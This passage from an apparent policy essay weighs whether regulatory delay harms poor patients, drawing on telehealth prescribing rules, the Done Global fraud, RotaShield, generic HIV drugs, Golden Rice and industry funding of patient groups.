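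| State | Still in treatment after 90 days, started remotely | Still in treatment after 90 days, started in person |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 48% | 44% |
| Ohio | 32% | 28% |

They found no link between starting remotely and nonfatal overdose in either state. This is good evidence against the main safety worry, that remote prescribing would be worse than a first visit in person. The evidence that remote care was better is weaker, because patients or their clinics chose how to start. The difference was small, four extra patients in every hundred, and could be explained by remote care attracting patients who were already more likely to persist.

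To learn whether waivers bring in new patients, researchers have to count everyone who starts treatment, whether by telehealth or in person. Research on states' own telehealth policies found no effect on how many people started. Kao-Ping Chua of the University of Michigan and colleagues also found little change in the national rate at which Americans began buprenorphine between late 2018 and late 2022. The waivers may still have helped, since the pandemic closed many clinics and the rate might otherwise have fallen. State comparisons may also miss a benefit, because when the federal government lifts its own rules everywhere at once, a state policy may have little left to change.

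Another rule change had a similar result. Until January 2023, doctors needed a special federal permit to prescribe buprenorphine for addiction, and many people blamed the permit for the shortage of treatment. Chua and colleagues reported in 2024 that after Congress abolished the permit, more doctors prescribed the drug, but the number of patients taking it did not noticeably rise. Many people with opioid addiction don't seek treatment, and others can't find a doctor willing to treat them or a pharmacy that stocks the drug.

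### Who used telehealth?

The people advocates demanded access for did use telehealth, but often in a different way from richer patients. In a health department analysis of a 2021 national survey, 23% of adults had used telehealth in the previous four weeks. The share was higher among people with household incomes below $25,000 (27%), Black people (27%) and people on Medicaid (29%). Poorer people are also ill more often, so these figures do not show that they got as much care as they needed.

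Video was much more common among telehealth users with high incomes. Among users with household incomes of $100,000 or more, 69% had used video, compared with 38% of users who had not finished high school. The share was 62% for white users, 54% for Black users and 51% for Latino users. Users who had not used video had only talked on the phone.

Clinics for poor patients depended even more on the phone. Lori Uscher-Pines, of the research organisation RAND, and her colleagues studied 41 federally funded health centres in California between March and August 2020. About 48% of primary care visits were by phone and 3% by video. If Medicare and Medicaid had paid only for video, as Medicare generally did before 2020, most patients seen remotely would have lost that care. A phone call can be enough to adjust a dose or renew a prescription, but on the phone a doctor can't look at a rash or notice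 that a patient seems confused or unkempt.

Rural patients used telehealth less than people in cities, although distance is the most common reason for demanding it. In the first year of the pandemic, 33% of Medicare patients in rural areas used telehealth, compared with 45% in cities, according to the health department's inspector general. Sid Khurana, a psychiatrist in Las Vegas, told *Newsweek* that one of his rural patients might face a six-hour drive without telehealth (Backus, 2026, *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth*).

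About 12 million Americans, roughly one in thirty, lack adequate broadband, according to a September 2026 estimate, and they live disproportionately in the places with the fewest doctors. No change in medical rules can give them a video visit, so the phone waivers matter most for them. Those waivers are still temporary for Medicare patients outside mental health care.

### Done Global

The worst known abuse of the waivers came from Done Global, which sold treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) by monthly subscription. Stimulants are in Schedule II, so without the waiver Done's clinicians would have had to see each new patient in person before prescribing them. The IRS, which helped investigate the company, describes what they did instead in *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced to 72 months* (2026).

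Done spent more than $40 million on social media advertising, some of it aimed at people whose only problem was trouble concentrating. It limited first appointments to half the usual length and pressed clinicians to prescribe. It fired or refused to hire those who would not, and paid others up to $60,000 a month. After the first appointment, software produced a refill request each month and a clinician signed it, in some cases within 30 seconds. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician, and refills continued after patients had died. David Brody, the clinical president, prescribed 394,324 pills to 6,559 people he had never evaluated, an average of about 60 each.

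The company unlawfully distributed more than 37 million Adderall pills and defrauded insurers of over $12 million. A jury convicted Brody and the founder, Ruthia He, in November 2025. On 7 July 2026 the founder received six years in prison and Brody two, with a fine of $1 million each.

Maxwell (2026), in *SF Telehealth CEO Gets Six Years In Prison, $1 Million Fine*, describes the scheme at Done as exploiting relaxed pandemic rules. Those rules did make Done's growth possible, because a company that had to see each customer once in person could not have signed people up across the country through advertisements. But the Ryan Haight Act requires only one examination, so it would not have stopped years of automatic refills. Prescribing without a medical reason was illegal throughout. National pharmacy chains began blocking Done's prescriptions in 2022, and the founder set up a second company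 to get around them. Prosecutors did not charge her until 2024.

The harm fell partly on people who had not knowingly accepted any risk. Three mothers testified that they had begged Done to stop prescribing to their children, who had bipolar disorder, psychosis brought on by Adderall or other conditions that stimulants can worsen. Other patients probably did have ADHD and needed continued treatment, but they relied on a criminal business for it and lost their prescriber. After the arrests in June 2024, the CDC warned that 30,000 to 50,000 people might lose access to their medicine and turn to counterfeit pills, which often contain fentanyl.

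Done also operated during an Adderall shortage, which the FDA declared in October 2022. People with long-standing prescriptions went from pharmacy to pharmacy looking for pills. Done's share of the market was too small to have caused the shortage. At 60 pills a month, its 37 million pills equal about 620,000 monthly prescriptions over several years, while pharmacies filled about 41 million Adderall prescriptions in 2021 alone.

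### The DEA's rule of December 2026

The DEA's first proposal for a permanent rule, in 2023, would have required an in-person visit for most patients who started a controlled drug remotely, and tens of thousands of people objected. The agency extended the waivers four times while it worked on a new version. Its second proposal, in January 2025, included the special registration that Congress had asked for, with strict conditions. It published the final version on 2 December 2026.

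DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) creates two registrations for clinicians who prescribe to patients they have never examined in person. One covers Schedules III to V, including buprenorphine and Xanax. The other adds Schedule II and is open only to clinicians in certain fields. *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026) lists seven: psychiatry, hospice care, palliative care, long-term care, paediatrics, neurology and oncology. Clinicians must also register for each state where they treat patients remotely, at $55 per state every three years.

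Before prescribing, the clinician has to check state databases of controlled-drug prescriptions, which show whether the patient is already getting similar drugs from someone else. The DEA proposed requiring a check of every state's database but concluded that this was not feasible. Clinicians must instead check the databases for the patient's state, their own state, any state that shares data with either, and any other state where they have reason to believe the patient could fill the prescription.

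The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the existing waiver continues until 15 August. The DEA expects to open applications around 15 June, and clinicians who apply by the August deadline may keep prescribing while they wait. Pharmacies must start reporting data on these prescriptions in January 2028, and clinicians must start in 2032.

The agency dropped several proposals after reading 6,475 comments. Clinicians won't have to write at least half of their Schedule II prescriptions for patients seen in person, or be in the same state as the patient. Telehealth companies won't need their own registration, which the law firm Epstein Becker Green had identified as a significant part of the 2025 proposal.

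Dropping the check on companies is hard to defend after the Done case. The new system checks clinicians one at a time, but Done itself set the length of appointments, wrote the refill software and replaced clinicians who objected. Prosecutors can still charge a company with crimes, as they did with Done, but that took years. The pharmacy reports may help, because a doctor who prescribes stimulants to thousands of strangers should be easy to find in the data. They would help more if they began before 2028.

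Telehealth companies still consider the rule too strict. ATA Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, welcomed the dropped proposals but objected that most primary care doctors can't prescribe Schedule II drugs remotely to patients they haven't met. It also called the database standard open-ended and complained that pharmacists still have no guidance on which telehealth prescriptions to refuse. The limit on primary care doctors matters most in areas without specialists. It doesn't affect a family doctor who has already examined the patient, so it mainly affects people with no local doctor, whom the access argument is meant to help.

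Others fear that the rule is too loose. Kuntz notes that some of the comments warned about overprescribing stimulants. In 2023 Dan Reck, head of the addiction treatment company MATClinics, told the DEA that without regular in-person visits and drug tests, some remote providers would become "buprenorphine mills". Companies that treat patients in clinics gain from a rule that requires in-person visits, though that doesn't make the warning wrong.

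The evidence so far is against the fear that the waivers would increase harm from buprenorphine. Lauren Tanz of the CDC and colleagues found that the drug was involved in fewer than 3% of opioid overdose deaths between July 2019 and June 2021, nearly always alongside other drugs, and that the share did not rise after the waivers. The case of Done, a telehealth company, shows that the fear is better founded for stimulants, so the DEA's decision to treat buprenorphine more leniently makes sense.

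### Who may monitor patients at home?

A dispute in the autumn of 2026 raised the same question about payment. Medicare pays doctors for remote monitoring, in which a device in the patient's home, such as a blood pressure cuff, sends readings to the practice. Many practices hire an outside company to supply the devices and phone the patients. In July the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, proposed to stop paying for monitoring by outside companies, starting in January 2027.

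*Many Medicare Patients Could Lose Access to Remote Monitoring Devices* (Zionts, 2026) traces the proposal to two reports by the health department's inspector general, who was worried about fraud, poor data and patients who got no treatment from the clinician who prescribed the device. The first report, from 2024, found that about 43% of monitored patients had not received every part of the service, which includes setting up the device, collecting readings and using them in treatment. Medicare spent more than $500 million on remote monitoring that year.

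Opponents argued that the plan would reduce access to care. ChartSpan, which announced a coalition of providers and monitoring companies against the plan, had an obvious stake in it. Caroline Pearson, who heads a non-profit concerned with the cost of health care, expected rural communities to be among the hardest hit. Zionts describes Dianne Williams, a patient in rural Georgia, who said that the cuff and a monthly call from a nurse had helped her lose weight and lower her blood pressure. Small rural practices often can't spare a nurse to make such calls, so Pearson's prediction is plausible. But Williams also saw her doctor every three months, and the inspector general found that such visits were missing in other cases.

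CMS kept the ban but postponed it to January 2029 (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years*). A narrower rule could work sooner. Medicare could keep paying outside companies if the patient's own clinician had seen the patient recently and could show that someone had used the readings. This would protect Williams and cut off companies that mail devices to strangers and bill for them.

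### Applying the five conditions

The access argument is strongest for buprenorphine and ordinary phone visits. Both generally work, and the DEA could use its own records to trace the dangerous drugs it feared. Whether stimulants work depends on the diagnosis, and the telehealth company Done was paid whether or not the diagnosis was right.

The examination rule keeps Khurana's rural patient from getting care, since a willing psychiatrist and an affordable drug are both available. The rule would also have forced some people already in treatment to stop. But most people with untreated opioid addiction face other obstacles, because seven out of eight Medicare patients in Jones's pandemic group went without medication even with the rule lifted.

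Poor patients benefited as long as phone calls counted as visits. Rural patients benefited less than telehealth's advocates had suggested they would. Harm from a wrong prescription fell mostly on the patient, but patients whom the telehealth company Done had misled about having ADHD did not meaningfully accept that risk. Some of the harm, such as psychosis, can be hard to reverse.

Since 2008, the law had provided for a milder rule, a special registration for remote prescribers. If the DEA had issued that rule promptly, patients far from a doctor could have had legal access to these drugs more than a decade before the pandemic. The agency would also have had a list of approved remote prescribers in 2020, when Done began to grow, and would not have had to choose between requiring an examination for everyone and requiring one for no one.

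## Does regulatory delay fall hardest on the poor?

After the government lifted its telehealth rules, poor patients did use remote care, mostly by phone. But people who make the access argument usually also claim that delay hurts poor people most. That is often false in the first years after an approval, because richer people get new treatments first. It can be true over a longer period, because poor people are ill more often. The poor lost most when a product was already cheap and tested but still lacked official permission, or when a rich country dropped a vaccine over a risk that was tiny compared with the danger of the disease elsewhere.

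### Who gets a new treatment first

Victora, Vaughan and colleagues (2000), in *Explaining trends in inequities*, proposed the inverse equity hypothesis, that richer people take up new health programmes first, which widens the health gap between rich and poor. The gap would narrow only later, when the rich have little left to gain and the programmes reach the poor. Three datasets on child health in Brazil fitted the hypothesis. The gaps sometimes widened even while the health of both rich and poor children was improving.

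Victora, Joseph and colleagues (2018), in *The Inverse Equity Hypothesis*, tested the idea on 286 surveys from 89 low- and middle-income countries, using the share of births that took place in a health facility. The gap between rich and poor was widest when the national share was about half. At low shares, the richest fifth of families pulled ahead of everyone else, and once the share passed 60%, the poorest fifth lagged behind the rest. Governments can change this order, as Peru did by introducing new vaccines first in its most vulnerable regions, according to *Trends in coverage following an equity-oriented strategy for introducing new vaccines*.

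The order in which people get a treatment affects who loses from a delay. Suppose a regulator approves a drug a year late, which delays every later step by a year. The figures in this table are invented.

| Year after approval | Rich patients treated | Rich patients who miss out because of the delay | Poor patients treated | Poor patients who miss out because of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
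| 2 | 70% | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| 3 | 80% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 80% | 0% | 60% | 20% |

When a treatment is delayed by a year, each group loses one year of treatment at the coverage it eventually reaches. If that coverage is 80% for the rich and 60% for the poor, every 100 rich patients lose 80 years of treatment, half of them in the first year, and every 100 poor patients lose 60, most of them later. If the disease is three times as common among the poor, they lose 180 years of treatment for every 80 that the rich lose. So the poor can lose more in total even though they get the treatment later.

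But a delay in approval doesn't always delay the later steps. Many poor patients get a drug only when cheap copies appear, and the copies usually can't be sold until a patent expires. A patent normally runs for 20 years from the date the company applies for it, no matter when a regulator approves the drug. The US and some other countries extend patents to make up for part of the time lost. Without an extension, a year's delay means that patients who can pay the full price lose a year of treatment, while those waiting for the copy get it no later than they would have anyway.

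### American HIV deaths after 1996

The US approved its first effective combinations of HIV drugs around the start of 1996. *Widening Socioeconomic, Racial, and Geographic Disparities in HIV/AIDS Mortality* (Singh, Azuine and Siahpush, 2013) analysed all 479,833 HIV deaths in the country between 1987 and 2011. The death rate fell from 16.1 per 100,000 people in 1995 to 2.4 in 2011, but the ratio of Black to white death rates rose from 4.7 to 7.9.

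The figures by wealth are better evidence for the hypothesis. Singh and colleagues sorted counties by poverty, education, housing and similar measures. Until 1995, HIV deaths rose by about 14% a year in poor, middle-ranked and better-off counties. After that, they fell by 12.4% a year in the better-off counties and 8.2% in the most deprived. By 2005–2009, the HIV death rate in the most deprived counties was 3.6 times the rate in the better-off ones, up from 1.9 times in 1987.

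The racial gap is harder to attribute to the drugs. It was 3.1 times in 1987 and had already grown before the combination drugs existed, because deaths were rising faster among Black Americans. In 2009 Black Americans also caught HIV at eight times the white rate, about the same as the ratio of deaths. Much of the gap may therefore reflect differences in infection, and only part of it differences in treatment.

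Ratios can also give the wrong impression of who gained more. The gap between the two death rates shrank after 1995, so the Black death rate fell by more deaths per 100,000 people than the white rate did. If regulators had delayed the drug combinations by a year, the delay would probably have caused more deaths per 100,000 among Black Americans than among white Americans. This supports the access argument, even though the white death rate fell by a larger proportion.

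The gap eventually began to narrow, as Victora and colleagues would expect. Azzam and Khaled (2025), in *The Gap Is Getting Closer*, found that the ratio of Black to white death rates rose by about 1% a year from 1999 to 2007, then fell by about 2% a year until 2023. The ratio therefore began to fall about eleven years after the combinations arrived. Among people aged 25 to 34, it did not improve.

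The FDA cannot be blamed for any of those eleven years, because it had already approved the drugs. Many patients lacked the money or medical care to get them. According to Padamsee, private insurers had dropped patients with HIV, and others lost their cover when they became too ill to work. Many could get Medicaid only after spending nearly everything they had. From 1990 a federal law, the Ryan White CARE Act, paid for drugs and care for some of the people left out. Singh and colleagues report that in 2003–2007 HIV death rates were still 14% higher for every extra five percentage points of a county's population that lacked insurance, and 28% higher in counties short of doctors.

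### RotaShield

The strongest case for the access argument is RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus made by the American company Wyeth. Rotavirus infects almost every child by the age of five and causes severe diarrhoea, and children die of dehydration where they can't get fluids. The FDA approved RotaShield in August 1998. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Vaccine That Almost Wasn't* (2005), about a million American infants had received it by the following spring, when doctors began to report cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The condition is treatable but can kill.

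Wyeth suspended distribution of RotaShield in July 1999. On 22 October the committee that advises the US government on vaccines withdrew its recommendation, and the company took the vaccine off the market, according to the government's page *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. The best later estimate was one extra case of intussusception for every 10,000 vaccinated infants.

In the US, rotavirus killed 20 to 60 children a year out of about four million born, or roughly one in 100,000. The vaccine would therefore have caused several bowel blockages for each death it prevented. It would also have prevented many of the 50,000 hospital stays rotavirus caused each year, so the decision was debatable even for American children. HealthDay's *Rotavirus Vaccine Danger Questioned* (2001) reported a government study that found slightly fewer hospital admissions for intussusception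 during the months RotaShield was in use.

In the poorest countries, rotavirus killed about 50 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine that worked only half the time would have prevented 25 of those deaths and caused one bowel blockage. The bioethicist Charles Weijer calculated that, in the worst case, the vaccine would kill 2,000 to 3,000 children a year across the developing world. VAX's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus* compares this with the 600,000 whom rotavirus was killing. Even then, the vaccine would have saved lives on balance if it had prevented more than one in 200 rotavirus deaths.

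At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2000, some health ministers from poor countries were unwilling to use RotaShield without trial results from countries like theirs. Wyeth had run its main trials in the US, Finland and Venezuela, and oral vaccines often work less well where children are malnourished. They also had a political reason to hesitate. The Los Angeles Times article *After Decades, Developing World Is Still Waiting for a Vital Vaccine* reported that officials in Africa and Asia did not want their countries to look like a dumping ground for a vaccine that Americans had rejected.

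Trials in Africa and Asia could have resolved the scientific doubt, but RotaShield's manufacturer had stopped making it. A small Minnesota company acquired the licence and struggled to find buyers. George Armah and colleagues finally tested the vaccine in Ghana, giving the first dose soon after birth, and reported in 2013 that it prevented about 60% of rotavirus illness.

The replacements took years to arrive:

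| Event | Years after the withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Mexico licenses Rotarix, made by GlaxoSmithKline (2004) | 5 |
| The US licenses RotaTeq, made by Merck (2006) | 7 |
| WHO recommends rotavirus vaccine for children everywhere (2009) | 10 |
| Still no low-income country has adopted one (July 2011) | 12 |
| WHO clears two Indian vaccines that cost less than $1 a dose (2018) | 19 |

Part of the delay came from the safety standard that the RotaShield episode created. Merck and GlaxoSmithKline each tested its vaccine in more than 60,000 infants to rule out a similar risk. The trials showed no extra cases of intussusception, but they ran in richer countries and Latin America. Merck wanted only places where hospitals could treat a blocked bowel quickly. Trials of whether the vaccines worked in Africa and Asia, which mattered most to poor countries, came afterwards. *The Rotavirus Vaccine Story*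 reports that the vaccines gave 50% to 64% protection in those trials, and WHO then made its global recommendation.

By 2018 WHO was using a looser standard. It cleared the two Indian vaccines after trials of fewer than 10,000 infants each, too few to detect a rare side effect, and countries monitored for problems during use. Studies of modern rotavirus vaccines have found a small extra risk of intussusception in richer countries, one to six cases per 100,000 infants, but no extra risk in sub-Saharan Africa or India. In 2000 WHO could likewise have asked for a trial of RotaShield in Africa large enough to show whether the vaccine worked, followed by monitoring.

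Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, argue that the failure to test and use RotaShield in developing countries may have led to millions of deaths. That estimate is probably too high. If rotavirus killed 500,000 children a year in those countries, and the vaccine was 60% effective and reached 70% of children, it would have prevented about 210,000 deaths a year, or 1.5 million over seven years. Even that total assumes that every poor country had started vaccinating at once.

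Poor countries were unlikely to adopt RotaShield quickly, because it cost $38 a dose and each child needed three doses. Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, began work only in 2000. Five years after the US licensed RotaTeq, no low-income country was using a rotavirus vaccine, and by 2020 only about half of the world's children lived in countries that used one. A lower estimate, in the hundreds of thousands of deaths, is easier to defend, and it would still be far greater than any harm the American decision prevented.

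No American rule stopped Ghana or India from using RotaShield, but American parents and insurers were the only customers paying for it, and Wyeth stopped making the vaccine when the US decision ended that market.

### Generic HIV drugs and the FDA's fast route

In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered the charity Médecins Sans Frontières a generic copy of an HIV drug combination for $350 per patient per year. The branded drugs cost more than $10,000 in rich countries. By October 2003 the Clinton Foundation had negotiated a price of about $140 with several generic makers. Cipla and other companies also combined three drugs in one pill, so patients could take one pill twice a day.

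At the end of 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were on HIV treatment, out of several million who needed it. That year President Bush announced a $15 billion programme to fight AIDS abroad, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR). WHO had already cleared the three-in-one generic pills through prequalification, the process it had used since 2001 to inspect factories and review drugs for international buyers. But the US government would pay only for drugs that the FDA or a similarly strict regulator had approved.

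Randall Tobias, a former head of the drug company Eli Lilly who ran the programme, argued that WHO was not a regulator and that Africans should not get lower-quality drugs than Americans. Critics suspected that the rule was meant to protect American brands. In January 2005 GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the programme offered a narrower choice of drugs than other donors, and that its branded combinations cost up to $328 more per patient each year than generics. A difference of $328 would come to more than $650 million a year for the two million people the government had promised to treat.

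The worry about quality had a real basis. In 2004 WHO removed several Indian HIV drugs from its list after finding faults in the studies meant to show they matched the originals. Ranbaxy, one of the manufacturers, then withdrew all its HIV drugs from the list. In 2013 it pleaded guilty in the US to selling adulterated drugs and making false statements to the FDA. But WHO's own inspections uncovered the faulty studies, which is evidence that its checks worked. Ranbaxy had also misled the FDA, so approval by a stricter regulator did not guarantee quality either.

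In May 2004 the US government announced a compromise. The FDA would review generic HIV drugs in as little as two to six weeks if PEPFAR planned to buy them. A drug still under patent in the US would get "tentative approval", so PEPFAR could buy it for use abroad but the company couldn't sell it in the US. The FDA cleared the first generic in January 2005 and the first three-in-one pill in 2006, more than two years after WHO had cleared one.

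Moran, Strub-Wourgaft and colleagues (2011), in *Registering New Drugs for Low-Income Countries*, count 100 products that the FDA had approved by this route by June 2009, of which 71 were copies of existing drugs and seven were new versions for children. WHO added the products to its own list automatically, so other donors could buy them. Charles Holmes and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2010 that generics rose from 15% of the HIV drugs PEPFAR bought in 2005 to 89% in 2008, which saved an estimated $323 million over the four years.

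The HIV drugs worked, their makers wanted to sell them and the US government had the money to buy them, so the approval rule kept it from buying the cheapest pills. The rule did not stop other donors from buying them. The faster approval route kept an independent check on quality and removed most of the delay, as a milder rule should. Treatment still did not reach everyone, since price was only one obstacle. In 2024, 9.4 million of the 40.8 million people with HIV were not receiving treatment, according to *Socioeconomic inequalities in HIV/AIDS mortality in urban areas of three Spanish cities*.

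### Why African approvals are slow

An African country's regulator normally has to register a new drug before anyone there can use it. Vincent Ahonkhai and colleagues at the Gates Foundation reported in *PLoS ONE* in 2016 that approval in sub-Saharan Africa typically came four to seven years after a company first applied to a regulator in a rich country.

Much of that time was spent waiting. Companies usually apply in rich countries first, because the profits are there. Moran and colleagues found that most African regulators then waited for a Western regulator or WHO to decide before they started work. Applying everywhere at once therefore saved companies little time. WHO's reviews took two years on average and covered few diseases. A 2010 WHO study found that 90% of regulators in the region could not properly carry out their functions, so waiting for an outside decision was often their only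 safe option.

Relying on a foreign regulator also carries a safety risk. The FDA approved rifapentine, a tuberculosis drug, after trials that excluded patients with HIV. The omission mattered little for Americans, but in some African countries up to 70% of tuberculosis patients also have HIV, so the trial data could not support using the drug there. Moran and colleagues therefore proposed that African regulators review drugs meant for Africa jointly with European or American ones.

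The European Union had created a shorter route, called Article 58, in 2004. European experts work with WHO and specialists from the countries concerned to assess drugs for use outside the EU. Their reviews took two and a half months on average, but by 2011 companies had submitted only four products. The route gave companies no right to sell in Europe and no tax breaks, so they had little reason to use it.

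The process can be much faster, as it was for lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 young women who received it caught HIV, while 16 of 1,068 women taking a daily pill did. The FDA approved it on 18 June 2025. European experts reviewed it simultaneously for Europe and, under the successor to Article 58, for poorer countries. WHO cleared it on 6 October and South Africa registered it on 27 October, four months after the US. Zambia and Eswatini received their first doses in November.

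Once approval came that quickly, the remaining obstacles were price and supply. Gilead, the manufacturer, charges about $28,000 a year in the US. In September 2025 it agreed to supply the drug without profit to up to two million people in poorer countries over three years. The American government and the Global Fund, an international health fund, would pay. About 1.3 million people catch HIV each year, and many more are at risk. The American government wanted to focus on pregnant and breastfeeding women. It also declined to pay for doses for South Africa, which has more people with HIV than any other country and had hosted much of the trial. South Africa therefore turned to the Global Fund for the supplies it planned to use from 2026.

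Gilead has licensed six companies to make generic versions of lenacapavir, its HIV prevention drug, for 120 countries. Two of them, Dr. Reddy's and Hetero, agreed to sell it for about $40 a year from 2027. Until then, African programmes depend on how much Gilead makes and how much donors buy. The licence leaves out Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Peru, although volunteers in all four took part in the drug's second large trial. People there may wait years for it because of a patent rather than safety regulation.

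### Golden Rice

The same dispute exists in farming. Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A can blind young children and makes them more likely to die of infections. The companies and universities that own the technology agreed to let poor farmers grow it without paying extra, so price was not the obstacle.

In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade because Golden Rice was delayed. They assumed the rice could have been available from the early 2000s and estimated the benefit India had gone without, rather than counting losses in hospital records. They also calculated that the government's perceived costs must have been at least $199 million a year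 to justify waiting, and they read this figure as a measure of the power of the rice's opponents.

That estimate depends on a rice that was ready for farmers, and there wasn't one. The first version, reported in 2000, contained very little beta carotene. In 2005, scientists at the company Syngenta produced one with up to 23 times as much. Breeders then had to cross it into varieties that Asian farmers grow. In 2014, the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines said its version yielded less than comparable local rice.

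Haritha Bollinedi and colleagues in India later found that one of the main lines did badly because the inserted genes had disrupted one of the plant's own genes, which left the plants stunted and pale. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover have argued that such breeding problems, rather than protesters or regulators, caused most of the delay.

Regulation may still have slowed the breeding. Ingo Potrykus, one of the inventors, complained in *Nature* in 2010 that the rules had delayed the project by about ten years. Each line of modified rice needs its own expensive safety file, so breeders have to commit early to one or two lines, and a bad choice can set them back years. Nobody knows what breeders would have done under looser rules, so nobody can tell how much of the delay regulation caused. Protesters also destroyed a field trial in the Philippines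 in August 2013.

The case against the regulators is clearer after 2017, by which time breeders had switched to a better line of Golden Rice and applied for approval. The Philippines approved the rice as food in December 2019 and in July 2021 became the first country to let farmers grow it. In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permit in a case brought by farmers' groups and Greenpeace, ruling that scientists had not settled whether the rice was safe. Regulators in Australia, Canada and the US had found no safety problem. Bangladesh received an application in November 2017 and still had not approved the rice years later.

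The loss since then is probably smaller than Wesseler and Zilberman's figure suggests. About 15% of young Filipino children lacked vitamin A in 2018, down from 40% in 2003, as the country gave out capsules and added vitamins to food. Golden Rice would mainly help the families those programmes miss, who are poor and eat little besides rice. In this case, unlike most, the people named in the access argument would therefore be the ones to benefit.

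### When a rule was what kept a product from the poor

In all these cases, a safety rule kept a product from poor people only when the product already worked where they lived, had a supplier, and had a price that someone was willing to pay. Generic HIV pills met all three conditions in 2004, and Golden Rice has come close since 2017. In 1996, uninsured Americans with HIV had an approved drug but no way to pay for it. There is now too little funding for lenacapavir and too few doses.

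Faster approval of expensive new drugs does little for poor people at first. Faster approval of cheap copies helps them much more, because they can get the copies straight away. African regulators can save years by accepting a trusted foreign review, provided someone has tested the product in patients like those in their own countries.

To keep RotaShield, poor countries needed their own estimate of its risks and benefits, a trial in Africa, and a buyer who would keep the factory running after Americans stopped paying. Faster approval would not have helped, because they lost the vaccine after the FDA had approved it.

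## Who has gained from the access argument?

Companies campaign for access where they have customers. Poor countries never got RotaShield, partly because only Americans were paying for it. Companies have often gained even when patients did not, as with Roche's ddC and Done Global's stimulants. But established businesses have also used safety rules to keep out cheaper rivals, so a financial interest on one side doesn't show which side is right.

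### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained how moral and commercial interests can support the same rule. Yandle joined a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected businesses to welcome the removal of costly ones, but some feared that the council would succeed.

Yandle's example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists, a Protestant group with a long tradition of opposing alcohol, campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, also want the laws because they close the legal competition for a day. Politicians can vote for the laws and give the Baptists' reasons. The two groups need not meet, and the Baptists may be right about alcohol.

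Yandle mainly explained why governments make and keep rules, but the same alliance can form against a rule. Susan Dudley, who reviewed federal regulations under President George W. Bush, applied the theory to deregulation in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) and found that the winning moral arguments vary greatly between administrations.

In an access campaign, patients or poor people supply the moral case, and a company may pay for the travel, advertising and lobbying. The company benefits because a drug that reaches the market a year earlier can earn up to a year's extra sales before its patent expires. Patients also want a quick decision, but their interests differ from the company's on price and on proof that the drug works. Until a drug is found to be useless, the company can earn as much from it as from a good one, even though patients gain nothing from taking it.

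Most of the gains from the campaign for flibanserin, a drug for women with low sexual desire, went to the owners of Sprout Pharmaceuticals, the company that owned the drug. After the FDA rejected flibanserin in 2010 and 2013, Sprout helped pay for Even the Score, a campaign in which women's groups accused the agency of holding women's drugs to a tougher standard than men's. The groups had a fair complaint about the neglect of women's health. The FDA approved flibanserin in August 2015, although women taking it in trials had reported only about half to one more satisfying sexual experience a month than women on a placebo. Two days later Valeant, a larger drug company, agreed to buy Sprout for about $1 billion. Valeant then charged about $800 a month for the drug, twice what Sprout had reportedly planned.

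### Patient groups and drug company money

Most American patient groups take some industry money, but few depend on it. Matthew McCoy of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2017 that at least 83% of 104 large groups took industry money. The same year, Susannah Rose of the Cleveland Clinic and colleagues published a survey that included many small groups. About 67% had industry funding, 12% got more than half of their income from it, and 8% of the leaders felt pressure to adopt their donors' positions. *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare* (2026), a review of research from several countries, found that most groups did not depend on company money, although a few British ones did.

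The public often can't see these payments. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, researchers compared the drug maker Eli Lilly's list of grants with the recipients' websites. Only a quarter of the groups mentioned the money, and none gave the amount. Disclosure was more common in a study of 68 cancer groups, where 75% disclosed drug company sponsors, with a median of seven each.

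*Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* (2024) cites a systematic review that found four studies of whether funded groups side with their sponsors. In these studies, all on highly controversial issues, the groups generally supported their sponsors' interests. One dispute of this kind was over the CDC's 2016 guideline on prescribing opioids for chronic pain. Dora Lin of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues found that organisations funded by opioid makers were more likely to oppose it than organisations with no industry funding.

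*Industry funding of patient organisations in the UK* (Gentilini and Parvanova, 2023) compared 74 drug companies' payments to 341 British patient groups in 2020 with the companies' products. More than 90% of the money went to groups concerned with diseases for which the donor was selling or developing a drug. This doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind, because companies choose whom to fund, and a group may have agreed with its donor before it was paid. The money still affects the debate, because groups that agree with a company can afford staff and flights to hearings, while groups that want lower prices or longer trials have fewer wealthy donors.

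Figures on funding are also easy to misread. In 2016 the consumer organisation Public Citizen reported that about three-quarters of 147 patient groups that had opposed a Medicare plan to cut drug spending took industry money. About the same share of patient groups in general take it, so the figure alone does not link funding to opposition. Public Citizen would have needed to show that groups supporting the plan were less likely to take industry money.

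The National Alliance on Mental Illness had much closer ties to industry. Drug makers gave it nearly $23 million from 2006 to 2008, about three-quarters of its donations. It opposed the FDA's strongest warnings on ADHD drugs and antidepressants. The antidepressant warnings concerned suicidal behaviour in young people. The alliance may have had a point about antidepressants. Some later studies found that fewer young people got treatment after the warnings and that more attempted suicide by overdose, although other researchers dispute the link.

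### Did restricting DDT kill millions?

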